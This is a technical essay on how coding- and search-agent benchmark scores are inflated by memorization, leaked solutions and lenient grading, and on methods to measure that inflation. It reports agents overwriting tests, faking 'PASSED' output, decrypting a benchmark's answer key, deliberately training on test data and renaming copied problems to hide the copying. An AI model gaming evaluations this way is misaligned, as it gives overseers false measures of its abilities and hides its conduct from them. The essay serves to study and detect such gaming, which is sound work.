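The drops in score could also understate the effect of memory, because a model may still recognize a rewritten task. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 arithmetic questions. The training raised accuracy by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, so comparing the two would have shown a gap of only about 6 points.

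Models also keep some of the benefit of having seen the answers when tasks change in more than wording. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained models on the answers to half of a set of small programming tasks. Each task required choosing among four values, and nothing in the task revealed which was right. Singh trained a counterpart of each model on the other half to compare scores on the same tasks with and without exposure. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and still added 2.8 to 5.6 when Singh changed the database layout or the programming interface.

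Both experiments concentrated training on the leaked items, which probably leaves stronger traces than one bug fix among billions of web pages. Their results still make it hard to conclude much when a model continues to solve a rewritten task. For example, *Change2Task* (2026) compares historical coding tasks with regenerated versions. Four agents passed 975 of 2,400 attempts on the originals and 977 on the new versions, which could mean that memory gave them no advantage or that the advantage carried over to the rewritten tasks.

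### Tasks newer than the model

A task created after a model's training data ends avoids this problem, since the model can't have memorized its fix. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius automated the search for such tasks in *SWE-rebench* (2025). They applied selection rules like SWE-bench's to about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and the system checked each fix against its tests as SWE-bench does. This produced 21,336 tasks, and the benchmark for comparing models used 294 of them, each attempted five times. The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the issues are older than the model's release. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which also builds its tasks automatically and keeps adding new ones.

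Models do much worse on these benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 17.27% of the newer SWE-rebench tasks. In Badertdinov and colleagues' 2025 results, a DeepSeek model's score fell from 39.7% to 21.3%.

But the old and new tasks also differ in difficulty, which confounds the comparison. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues rely on automated checks and acknowledge that some of their tasks are badly described or unsolvable from the issue alone. Their model for judging whether a task's tests are correct agreed with human labels 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. Some unknown part of the 30-point difference is therefore not due to memorization.

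### Bugs fixed before and after a cutoff

Collecting old and new tasks in the same way removes part of this problem. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, gathered 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, all found by the same automated testing service. They split the crashes by whether developers fixed them before or after the end of January 2025, the published knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

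| Measure | Fixed before cutoff | Fixed after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro stopped the crash, first attempt | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' patch at least once in ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 stopped the crash, average of three attempts | 67.9% | 61.8% |

The paper's headline figure, that agents do "up to 25%" better on older bugs, is the relative difference between 33.0% and 26.3%, which are less than 7 points apart. With about 218 older and 316 newer bugs, a gap of 6 or 7 points would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the two groups were equally hard. Sonnet's results point the same way, but they come from the same bugs, so they don't make an unlucky split less likely.

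Huang and colleagues checked that the two groups covered mostly the same parts of the kernel and had similar patch sizes, but the groups may still differ in other ways. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) looks for sources of difficulty in the required patch, the repository and the issue description, and the kernel comparison matches the groups on only some of these.

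An agent can score higher on new tasks than on familiar ones if the new tasks are easier. In *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), an agent using GPT-4o solved 47.1% of the tasks dated after its training cutoff, which it couldn't have memorized. It solved only 27.6% of the earlier ones, even after an adjustment for the mix of projects. The newer tasks must have been much easier for it, whatever help it got from memory on the earlier ones.

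Similar scores on older and newer problems don't prove that memory played no part. *InteractBench* (2026) reports that six models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, show no sudden drop on programming problems from later years. The models may not have memorized the older problems, or the newer problems may have been easier. The form of the question also matters. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested models with questions based on scientific papers. Three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs when they had to fill in blanks in the original abstracts. The drop disappeared when the questions were new ones that a model had written from similar papers. Having a model rewrite the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, also removed a drop that earlier studies had treated as evidence of contamination.

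### Subtracting the difference in difficulty

If the new tasks are harder, they should also be harder for a model that saw neither set in training. A difference-in-differences estimate uses such a model to measure the change in difficulty and subtracts it. For an exposed model E and an unexposed model U:

*inflation ≈ (E(old) − E(new)) − (U(old) − U(new))*

Suppose the exposed model passes 70% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones, while the unexposed model passes 55% and 45%. Memory can't explain the unexposed model's 10-point drop, so the estimate is that 10 points of the exposed model's 20-point drop come from the new tasks being harder and the other 10 from memory. Without memory, the exposed model would have scored about 60% on the old tasks.

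This assumes that the change in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that at least the same tasks would be hard for both. When one model attempted 7,102 tasks in two agent frameworks, the two rankings of the tasks by pass rate had a correlation of 0.67. But even if the same tasks are hard for both models, one model can lose many more points than the other.

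The assumption is least plausible when the unexposed model is much weaker than the exposed one. Suppose the unexposed model passes 12% of the old tasks and 8% of the new ones. It drops only 4 points, so the estimate of inflation rises to 16 points, but it also loses a third of its passes. If the harder tasks reduce every model's passes by a third, an exposed model that passes 50% of the new tasks should pass 75% of the old ones. It actually passes 70%, which shows no inflation. The same four scores therefore indicate inflation if difficulty takes away a fixed number of points, but not if it takes away a fixed share of passes.

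In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, and their estimate of inflation depended on the comparison model. With GPT-5 as the comparison, they found no significant inflation for any of the five models they checked. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated inflation for their main model rose.

They also show that a model can do better on older questions without having memorized them. Four of five leading models did significantly better on the earlier half of a set of questions than on the later half, although every question was settled after their training cutoffs. A model's knowledge covers events close to its cutoff better than later ones. The same could happen with code, since a new Django bug may involve features added after the model's training. The comparison model therefore needs similar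 capability and knowledge that goes out of date at a similar rate.

Looking for a sudden drop at a model's training cutoff limits the influence of gradual changes. Zhang and Stadie did this with LiveCodeBench, using models with later cutoffs for comparison. GPT-4o's advantage fell by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither showed a significant drop at the other dates tested. This is good evidence that memory raised the scores, because a change in the problems would not coincide with each model's cutoff. However, the study tested older models writing short programs, not agents.

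Almost no model is suitable for comparison on SWE-bench Verified. All its tasks date from before the benchmark's publication in 2023, and a model that can't have seen any of the fixes would have to be older than the tasks. Models of that age passed under 2% of SWE-bench's tasks, so their scores can barely fall however much harder the new tasks are. Xiao and Cheng had a similar problem with 12 language models and 11 benchmarks, because every model could have seen the questions in 9 of the benchmarks.

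Benchmarks that regularly add new tasks suit this method better. Badertdinov and colleagues tested models on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. Four of the models came out before January and can't have seen either set. They scored 1.9 points higher on the later tasks on average, which suggests that those tasks were slightly easier. Nine other entries, from models released after 1 March, had the same average score on both sets. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore about 1.9 points of inflation on the January tasks. That is too small to separate from chance, since individual models in the second group ranged from losing 4.4 points to gaining 3.7. Models released in March or later also may not have been trained on January's fixes.

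Estimates based on only a few new tasks can be unreliable. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) has 16 results per setting on vulnerabilities newer than the models' cutoffs, but they all come from three vulnerabilities. It gives no before-and-after success rate because three vulnerabilities are too few and because the old and new tasks also differ in platform and difficulty.

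### A new task can have an old answer

New tasks keep a model from relying on a memorized fix, but an agent may still be able to look the fix up. SWE-rebench builds each task from an already merged pull request, so the fix is public before the task exists. If a bug in a calendar library was fixed last week, a model trained last year can't have memorized the fix, but its agent can download it with the library's newest release.

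Access to published fixes can also hide training contamination. Suppose an agent passes 70% of the old tasks, partly from memory, and would pass 50% of the new ones without help. If it finds enough published fixes to pass 65% of the new tasks, the drop shrinks from 20 points to 5, and the old score seems almost free of contamination. Evaluators therefore need to block access to the web and the repository's later history for both sets of tasks.

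Researchers can also write tasks that nobody has solved before. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that keep collecting recent tasks from those that use original ones. It takes the second approach, and experts write its tasks for codebases they know. An agent can't find a published fix for an original task until somebody posts the task and its solution. But *ExpertCrowd-SWE* selected its released tasks because they were hard for current models, so a lower score on them than on SWE-bench Verified would be little help in estimating how much memorization inflated the older score.

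## Re-grading the same answers more carefully

Closed reruns and rewritten tasks both make the agent start again, so its score can also change by chance. Re-grading avoids this by using better tests or human reviewers to judge the patches the agent has already submitted. Because the patches stay the same, any change in the verdict comes from the grading.

In the calendar task, a new test checking that 31 January 2024 plus one month gives 29 February would reject both the special case for 31 January and the patch that doesn't handle leap years. Re-grading therefore measures lenient grading and grader gaming together, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

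Better grading can also turn failures into passes. If *a* passes become failures and *b* failures become passes on *N* tasks, the score changes by

*S(regraded) − S(original) = (b − a) / N*

Only *a*/*N*, the share of answers wrongly accepted, is inflation. If a grader wrongly accepts 10% of answers and wrongly rejects another 10%, the total score is still correct, so an auditor who reports only the new score would miss both errors.

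The method also assumes that nothing except the grading has changed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes "task drift", in which a task changes after release because of new package versions, network resources or web content. Some tests also pass or fail at random. An auditor can catch both problems by first re-grading with the original tests and checking that the verdicts match the original ones.

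### When the original tests reject correct work

*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, November 2026) measured how much a benchmark's tests can change an agent's score. The benchmark has 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks rarely cover, such as Haskell and Kotlin. AI models reviewed agents' attempts at each task, looked for tests that rejected valid solutions or accepted wrong ones, and rewrote those tests. On 63 tasks the description stayed the same, so the team could grade the same patches with the old tests and the new ones. Opus 5.5 had attempted each of these tasks three times. Of its 189 patches, 55 (29.1%) passed the old tests and 127 (67.2%) passed the new ones.

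If the new tests are right, the old ones rejected at least 72 correct patches. But the new tests may be too generous, because the team used stored patches from the models it was evaluating to find faulty tests and check the repairs. People also struggle to agree on which tasks are faulty. Two engineers independently reviewed 65 tasks and gave the same verdict on only 40, which is little better than chance. After comparing notes, they rejected 51, including 21 of the 25 on which they had disagreed, typically because one had spotted a defect the other had missed.

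### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It didn't re-grade stored patches, but it looked for the flaws that would make a re-grade necessary. The audit covered the 731 public tasks:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests and the models' attempts at it. It flagged 286 tasks.
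2. Investigator agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and search the repository, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that the surrounding code makes clear. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
3. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed a judgment from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

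OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

Most of these defects lower scores. Tests that demand unstated details and descriptions that omit requirements or mislead the agent all make correct work fail. Only low-coverage tests raise scores, by letting incomplete fixes pass. The agent review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% (about 69 tasks).

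Those are shares of tasks, not of passes. Weak tests on these tasks inflate a score by at most 9.4 points, and probably by much less, since an agent can still write a complete fix for a poorly tested task. But the audit may have missed many weak tests. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task whose tests accept almost anything produces few failures to investigate.

The audit also leaves some passes unexplained. OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3% on the benchmark, or about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound. At least 105 passes were therefore on broken tasks, and low-coverage tests can explain at most about 69 of them. In the other 36 or more, the model passed a task whose defects should have made passing harder. It may have guessed what the tests required, but a copied or remembered fix would also have passed.

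### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released their revised benchmark, which also blocks network access. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking every problem that the project's final round of automated audits had flagged. When this led them to change a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch had to pass the hidden tests by following the new instructions.

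| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Likely effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct fixes can fail |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 | Correct fixes can fail |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Incomplete fixes can pass |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Task is easier than intended |
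| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct fixes can fail |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The main defect could make a correct fix fail in 403 of the 480 tasks, and could make the task too easy in only 56. But the total of 480 overstates how often the old benchmark misgraded answers. For 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grader from running a project's whole test suite when a small part was enough.

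In one task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the agent had to add a cache, but the tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache that never stores or returns anything would pass. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded all but one of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests. The remaining tasks may still include lenient tests that they missed.

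On the 642 remaining tasks, Opus 5 passed 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested passed 87.2%. Problems with the tasks therefore caused much of the earlier failure. Part of the evidence comes from re-grading the same answers. In 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the agent had edited a test data file that the hidden tests also changed. The old grader couldn't combine the two edits and failed the run, while the new grader restores the file first and can then test the patch.

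Other gains came from clearer instructions, and measuring them requires new runs. One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to keep each application's name unchanged, but the hidden test expected "Sample" where an agent would report "Sample.app". Every earlier run failed. After Dan and colleagues added the missing rule, all five systems they show passed. The agents had more information in the new runs, so the improvement doesn't come only from the grader.

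The rise to 99.4% also reflects newer models and the loss of 89 tasks. It doesn't show that grading is now strict enough, because any remaining weak tests would raise this score too.

### A second look at passing patches

In *SWE-Bench+* (October 2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues also reviewed by hand the SWE-bench patches that had already been accepted from an agent using GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, they judged 12.5% of its passing patches incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete. They called 55% of its passes suspicious overall, but that figure also includes passes where the issue text gave away the fix.

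In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (March 2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, not only the test files that the original pull request had changed. This showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong. To rule out random failures, they ran each relevant test 20 times on the gold patch.

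They then had a language model write tests that give different results on the agent's patch and the gold patch. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't classify the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the intended behaviour clearly enough. For example, one patch for matplotlib, a plotting library, lets users save and reload a figure, but the reloaded figure loses its link to the drawing canvas, and the issue doesn't specify whether that link should survive.

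Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of the passes were undeserved, counting only the patches that were certainly wrong, and that these passes inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (their abstract gives 6.2). If all 51 unclassified patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31% and 18 points. Extra tests can't narrow this range much, because someone first has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

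In June 2025, Yu, Zhu and colleagues published *UTBoost*, which used GPT-4o to write additional tests. When an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task from the related SWE-bench collection, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, but the original test removed values from both inputs at once. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only one input had gaps.

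They also found that the harness parsed its test logs incorrectly. In one Django task, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. After the researchers corrected the log reader and added the new tests, 169 patches that had previously passed on SWE-bench Verified failed. The top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, found far more. The researchers re-graded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. They wrote tests for code near the fix that the original tests never ran. They also had a model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. The average agent lost 14.6 points, within the range of 6 to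 18 points that the 2025 study implies, although the agents were different.

Some of those 2,184 rejections may be too harsh. In one Django task, agents had to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches did not. Those patches fail the new test because it uses a password that isn't text, such as a number. Whether that is a bug depends on whether Django should accept such passwords, and *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the issue doesn't mention them. The researchers used a model to rewrite tests that were too specific to the gold patch so that they would accept other correct fixes, but that step required the same kind of judgment.

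The method found gaps in about half of SWE-bench Verified tasks and at a similar rate in 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whereas OpenAI's reviewers placed 4.1% to 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks under low-coverage tests. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that clearly under-check the requested change, while Yu, Cao and colleagues searched for a wrong patch that would pass the tests. Given enough effort, an auditor can find such a patch for many ordinary test suites. The share of agents' actual passes that fail when re-graded is therefore more useful for estimating inflation than the share of tasks with a gap.

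OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores a month before that re-grade appeared, so these studies now matter mainly for interpreting older results. But newer benchmarks still take their tests from pull requests, and those tests were written to check one particular fix.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) replaced the tests with human judgment. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. The AI patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

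The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had once merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower on average with maintainers than with the automated grader, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

This gap is larger than the inflation from lenient grading. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because of its style and quality. Only the rejections for broken or missing functionality belong in an estimate of undeserved passes, because an agent that fixes the bug in clumsy code has still completed the SWE-bench task. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR doesn't treat the result as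 a limit on what the models can do, and newer models may do better.

### An agent that does nothing

A much easier check is to submit nothing and see whether the grader accepts it. A pass can't be the result of a shortcut, because the agent hasn't done anything.

In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service worker and can change records in a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) reported that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, and both a refusal and an empty response leave the database unchanged.

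The check identifies the tasks on which the grader passes a silent agent as well as one that looked up the ticket, read the rules and refused. The second agent earned its pass, so the 38% doesn't measure how much any other agent's score is inflated. An auditor has to read the transcripts for those tasks to tell the two apart.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised it. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares versions from June 2025 and March 2026 and finds substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The earlier empty-agent result therefore doesn't apply to the newer version, and the empty agent needs to be run again.

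Submitting an empty patch is less informative for SWE-bench and its successors, because every task has a test that fails on the unfixed code. The empty patch therefore fails by design, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for all 642 of their tasks. An almost correct answer is a harder test of such a grader. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) submit the gold patch, an empty patch, and the gold patch with one of its added lines removed. They count it as a defect in the grader if it accepts a patch they know to be wrong.

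A grader that rejects empty answers can still be easy to fool. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without solving any task. Kang explains in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that the agent could overwrite the test files. A pass obtained this way is grader gaming, because the agent has to change the tests to get it.

### Telling a mistake from a trick

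If a wrong answer passes but an empty one fails, auditors have to examine the code, what the agent could see and what it wrote while working.

Sometimes an agent's work serves only to affect the grade. Dan and colleagues tested a scripted agent that left the source code alone and replaced the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". The original harness gave it full marks. Re-grading the patch in a fresh container removes this trick, so a different verdict there is a reason to suspect gaming. It isn't proof, because ordinary work can also affect the original verdict. In some runs, temporary files left by a routine git command made the original grader test the unfixed code. A fresh container can't expose a forgery inside the patch itself, such as an imitation of a missing library, so Dan and colleagues search the patches for those separately.

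Code that handles only the tested case is more ambiguous. The issue mentions 31 January, so an agent could write a special case for that date because it thought the bug affected only that date. If the date had appeared only in the hidden test, the agent would almost certainly have seen the test. Similarly, a Mac scanner patch that reported "Sample" under the old instructions would have suggested that the agent knew the test or the fix, although it could also have been a lucky guess.

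If an agent couldn't see the tests, its error is more likely to be an honest mistake. Wang, Pradel and Liu note that the agents they studied had no access to the hidden tests. When many agents make the same omission, as with the 25 Django patches, the test probably has a natural blind spot. Agents can still game hidden tests, though, because they can often guess them from the issue, and some SWE-Bench Pro containers included them by accident.

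An agent's own words can help a grader identify a shortcut if the agent writes that a patch is only meant to satisfy the tests. But thinking about the tests is normal. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hidden tests while building a real feature, Django's `edit_only` parameter. Models also often leave their shortcuts out of their reasoning, so a grader can't rule one out just because the agent didn't mention it.

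A judge model can also accept a wrong answer that no agent would choose as a trick. Kang describes a WebArena task in which an agent had to work out how long a route takes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the benchmark marked this as correct although the right answer was 63 minutes. Without evidence that the agent worded its answer to confuse the judge, this is lenient grading.

In other cases, comparing the agent's patch with the gold patch doesn't show whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the program wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user switched off automatic evaluation. One agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, which stopped the false error but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu classify this as a fix that accidentally breaks something else. CAISI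 counted a similar patch by o4-mini, which disabled a failing check, as cheating. The agent may have skipped the check because it seemed unnecessary in that mode, or just to make the tests pass, and the patch would look the same either way. A test with an imaginary coordinate is enough to fail the patch, but it can't show why the agent skipped the check.

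## When several causes act in the same run

An agent working on the calendar task may already remember the published fix when it opens the library's newest release and copies the function. A transcript audit would label this run solution lookup, and a recall probe would point to training contamination. Both labels are correct, but removing either cause alone wouldn't change the score, because the agent could still write the fix from memory if web access were blocked, or find it on the web if it didn't remember it. An auditor who tested the two causes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

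Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), who train web-research agents in the *Glasseek* project, call these two routes external and internal leakage. Their harness blocks dataset sites, code repositories and any web address or search query that contains a benchmark's name. These filters only work against external leakage, so an agent can still use an answer it remembers.

### Leaked answers that an agent hardly needed

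*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* includes a test of Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of the questions, Gemini visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. It answered 99 of the 100 correctly with web search and 97 without it.

Search therefore added about two correct answers, including any that came from leaks. The result doesn't show whether Gemini answered the other 97 using medical knowledge or memorized questions, which exam-preparation sites have copied for years. If it used memorized questions, it could still answer them without medical knowledge after losing web access, so the 2-point drop would be a poor measure of how inflated the score is.

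Transcripts can make a leak look more important than it was. The same study recorded the tentative answers of another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, just before and just after it found a leaked answer. On MedQA, 3 of 39 answers were right before the leak and 35 after it. But without web search, the same agent answered 89.0% of all MedQA questions correctly, about the same as the 90% it got right after a leak. The "before" figure is low partly because the study counted missing answers as wrong.

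The questions with leaks may have been harder than average, so the agent could have needed some of the leaked answers. It probably needed more of them on MedXpertQA, a more difficult medical benchmark, where it scored 28.5% without search but got 16 of 22 questions right when it had found a leaked answer.

### Searches that start from memory

An agent can also combine memory and search in the same run. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), Fan and colleagues found that agents did worse with a useless search tool than with none. They also checked where the key information in each search query had first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had retrieved. The agents often guessed an answer and then used the web to check it.

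This makes it hard to tell from a BrowseComp score how well an agent can search. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same, at 60.4% and 61.4%. But without tools, MiniMax answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, while DeepSeek answered only 20.4%.

Fan and colleagues then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With tools, MiniMax scored 28.0% and DeepSeek 38.3%. The new questions don't seem inherently harder than BrowseComp's, since people solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. MiniMax's BrowseComp score evidently depended more on what it already knew.

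That knowledge isn't necessarily training contamination. A model can learn the facts behind a question from ordinary web pages without having seen the question, and Fan and colleagues warn that the usual contamination checks would miss this. Such knowledge inflates the score on a benchmark meant to measure search, but a benchmark of general research skill might reasonably reward it.

### Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

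In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.6 a month earlier, because an improved detection method had found more passes that relied on unintended solutions.

An agent can get such a pass by accident if it runs into a leaked answer while researching the question. It can also identify the question as part of a test and search for the test's answers. Opus 4.6 did this at least once, identifying the benchmark and decrypting its answer key, according to an OECD incident monitor entry, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

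Anthropic's correction gives a combined count for both kinds of behaviour. Anthropic flagged 11 passes in the multi-agent setup, blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the new answers were correct, so the score on the 1,266-question benchmark fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had counted all 11 passes as failures, the score would have been 85.94%.

For the best single-agent setup, Anthropic found 3 additional passes of this kind and marked them wrong without rerunning them. That score also fell by 0.24 points, from 83.97% to 83.73%, but only the multi-agent correction measures how much Opus 4.6's score dropped without the leaks.

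Anthropic also flagged 11 multi-agent passes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 5 of those passed again when rerun. Eleven questions are too few to conclude that Sonnet depended more on the leaks. Chance also accounts for some of the failures, since Opus 4.6 gets about 13% of BrowseComp questions wrong and would probably fail one or two of any 11 typical questions on a second attempt.

Opus 4.6 could have learned about the benchmark in training, during the run, or both. OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 and Anthropic's training data runs to May 2025, so it may include descriptions of the test. The model could also have seen the benchmark's name in a search result. Such clues are common in search results. For example, Tongyi DeepResearch's searches returned web addresses associated with datasets or exam sites on 401 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, although the study's filter was broad and some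 of these pages were probably harmless.

Knowing that a benchmark exists can tell an agent what to look for, though it isn't training contamination because it doesn't include the tasks or their solutions. A recall probe that asked Opus 4.6 for the answers might turn up nothing, even if the model needed something it learned in training to find the answer key. An auditor could instead give the model the questions without any tools and ask where they came from. If it named BrowseComp, its training would have been enough to recognize the test; if not, it more likely picked up the name during the run.

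### An agent that contaminated another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve small language models. Each agent has ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access to improve a model's performance on a target benchmark. The model starts with only basic training, and the agent's score is the model's final result on that benchmark. The rules forbid training on the benchmark's test data.

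One of the targets is BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. The public copy of BFCL on Hugging Face has a subset labelled "train" that contains the test data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four small models on this subset, across 12 runs. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking, a broad term for raising a score without improving the ability it measures, but they also say the agent often did not notice what the subset contained.

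In other agents, the contamination was clearly deliberate. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, and wrote in a code comment that it was repeating them to overfit the model to the test. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. In a wider audit, Rank and colleagues recorded 23 contamination flags across five agents, including 12 for Opus 4.6 in 84 runs.

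No single label fits these runs. The small model is contaminated in the strictest sense, because its training data includes the test questions. But the agent being evaluated, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, found the questions during its run, which is solution lookup. A recall probe could find no test data in GPT-5.1 Codex Max but would probably find it in the small model. Blocking access to the public dataset would have prevented the problem, although contamination normally calls for new tasks.

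Rank and colleagues use GPT-5.1 Codex to check the code from each run for forbidden data. If it finds any, the run gets the score of the untrained small model, which averages 1.5% on BFCL. The agent therefore loses all credit, including for whatever it could have achieved with permitted data. The check can also miss indirect contamination. Opus 4.6 trained one model on a public dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and this is harder to see in the code than a direct copy.

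The reliability of this check matters for one of the main results of *PostTrainBench*. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. The contaminated runs involved the same agent and benchmark, and the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check.

### Splitting one score

To see how overlapping causes affect the arithmetic, suppose that an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. An auditor can close lookup, remove the model's memory of the tasks, or do both, and gets these invented scores:

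| | Lookup open | Lookup closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory intact | 80 | 70 |
| Memory removed | 74 | 55 |

Closing lookup costs 10 passes and removing memory costs 6, which suggests a total of 16. But removing both costs 25. The simplest explanation is that the 80 passes break down as follows:

- 55 need neither lookup nor memory.
- 10 need lookup.
- 6 need memory.
- 9 need one of the two, and either will do.

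Those nine tasks don't show up in either separate test, because the agent remembers the fix when lookup is blocked and looks it up when it has no memory of it.

They also make a closed rerun look more reassuring than it should. Suppose the transcripts show that the agent copied the fix in 40 of its 80 passes, including all nine of these. After the auditor closes lookup, 30 of the 40 still pass, which is three quarters, the same as the rough estimate from Cursor's rerun. But the agent can solve only 21 of those 30 unaided, and it passes the other nine from memory.

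The size of the overlap comes from combining all four scores:

*S(both available) − S(lookup closed) − S(memory removed) + S(neither) = 80 − 70 − 74 + 55 = −9*

A negative result means that the routes mostly replace each other, and a positive one means that they mostly depend on each other. For example, an agent might pass a task by recognizing the benchmark from its training and then searching for the answer key. That pass disappears if the auditor removes either route, so both separate tests count it, and their sum can be larger than the joint effect.

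The −9 is a net figure, so the same four scores would result if 12 tasks could be passed by either route and 3 needed both. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to compare results task by task, over enough repeats to separate real changes from chance.

### Why the split is a convention

People often want to know how many of the 25 passes are due to lookup and how many to memory. The answer depends on which one the auditor removes first:

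| Order | Passes lost to closing lookup | Passes lost to removing memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup first | 10 (80 to 70) | 15 (70 to 55) |
| Memory first | 19 (74 to 55) | 6 (80 to 74) |
| Average | 14.5 | 10.5 |

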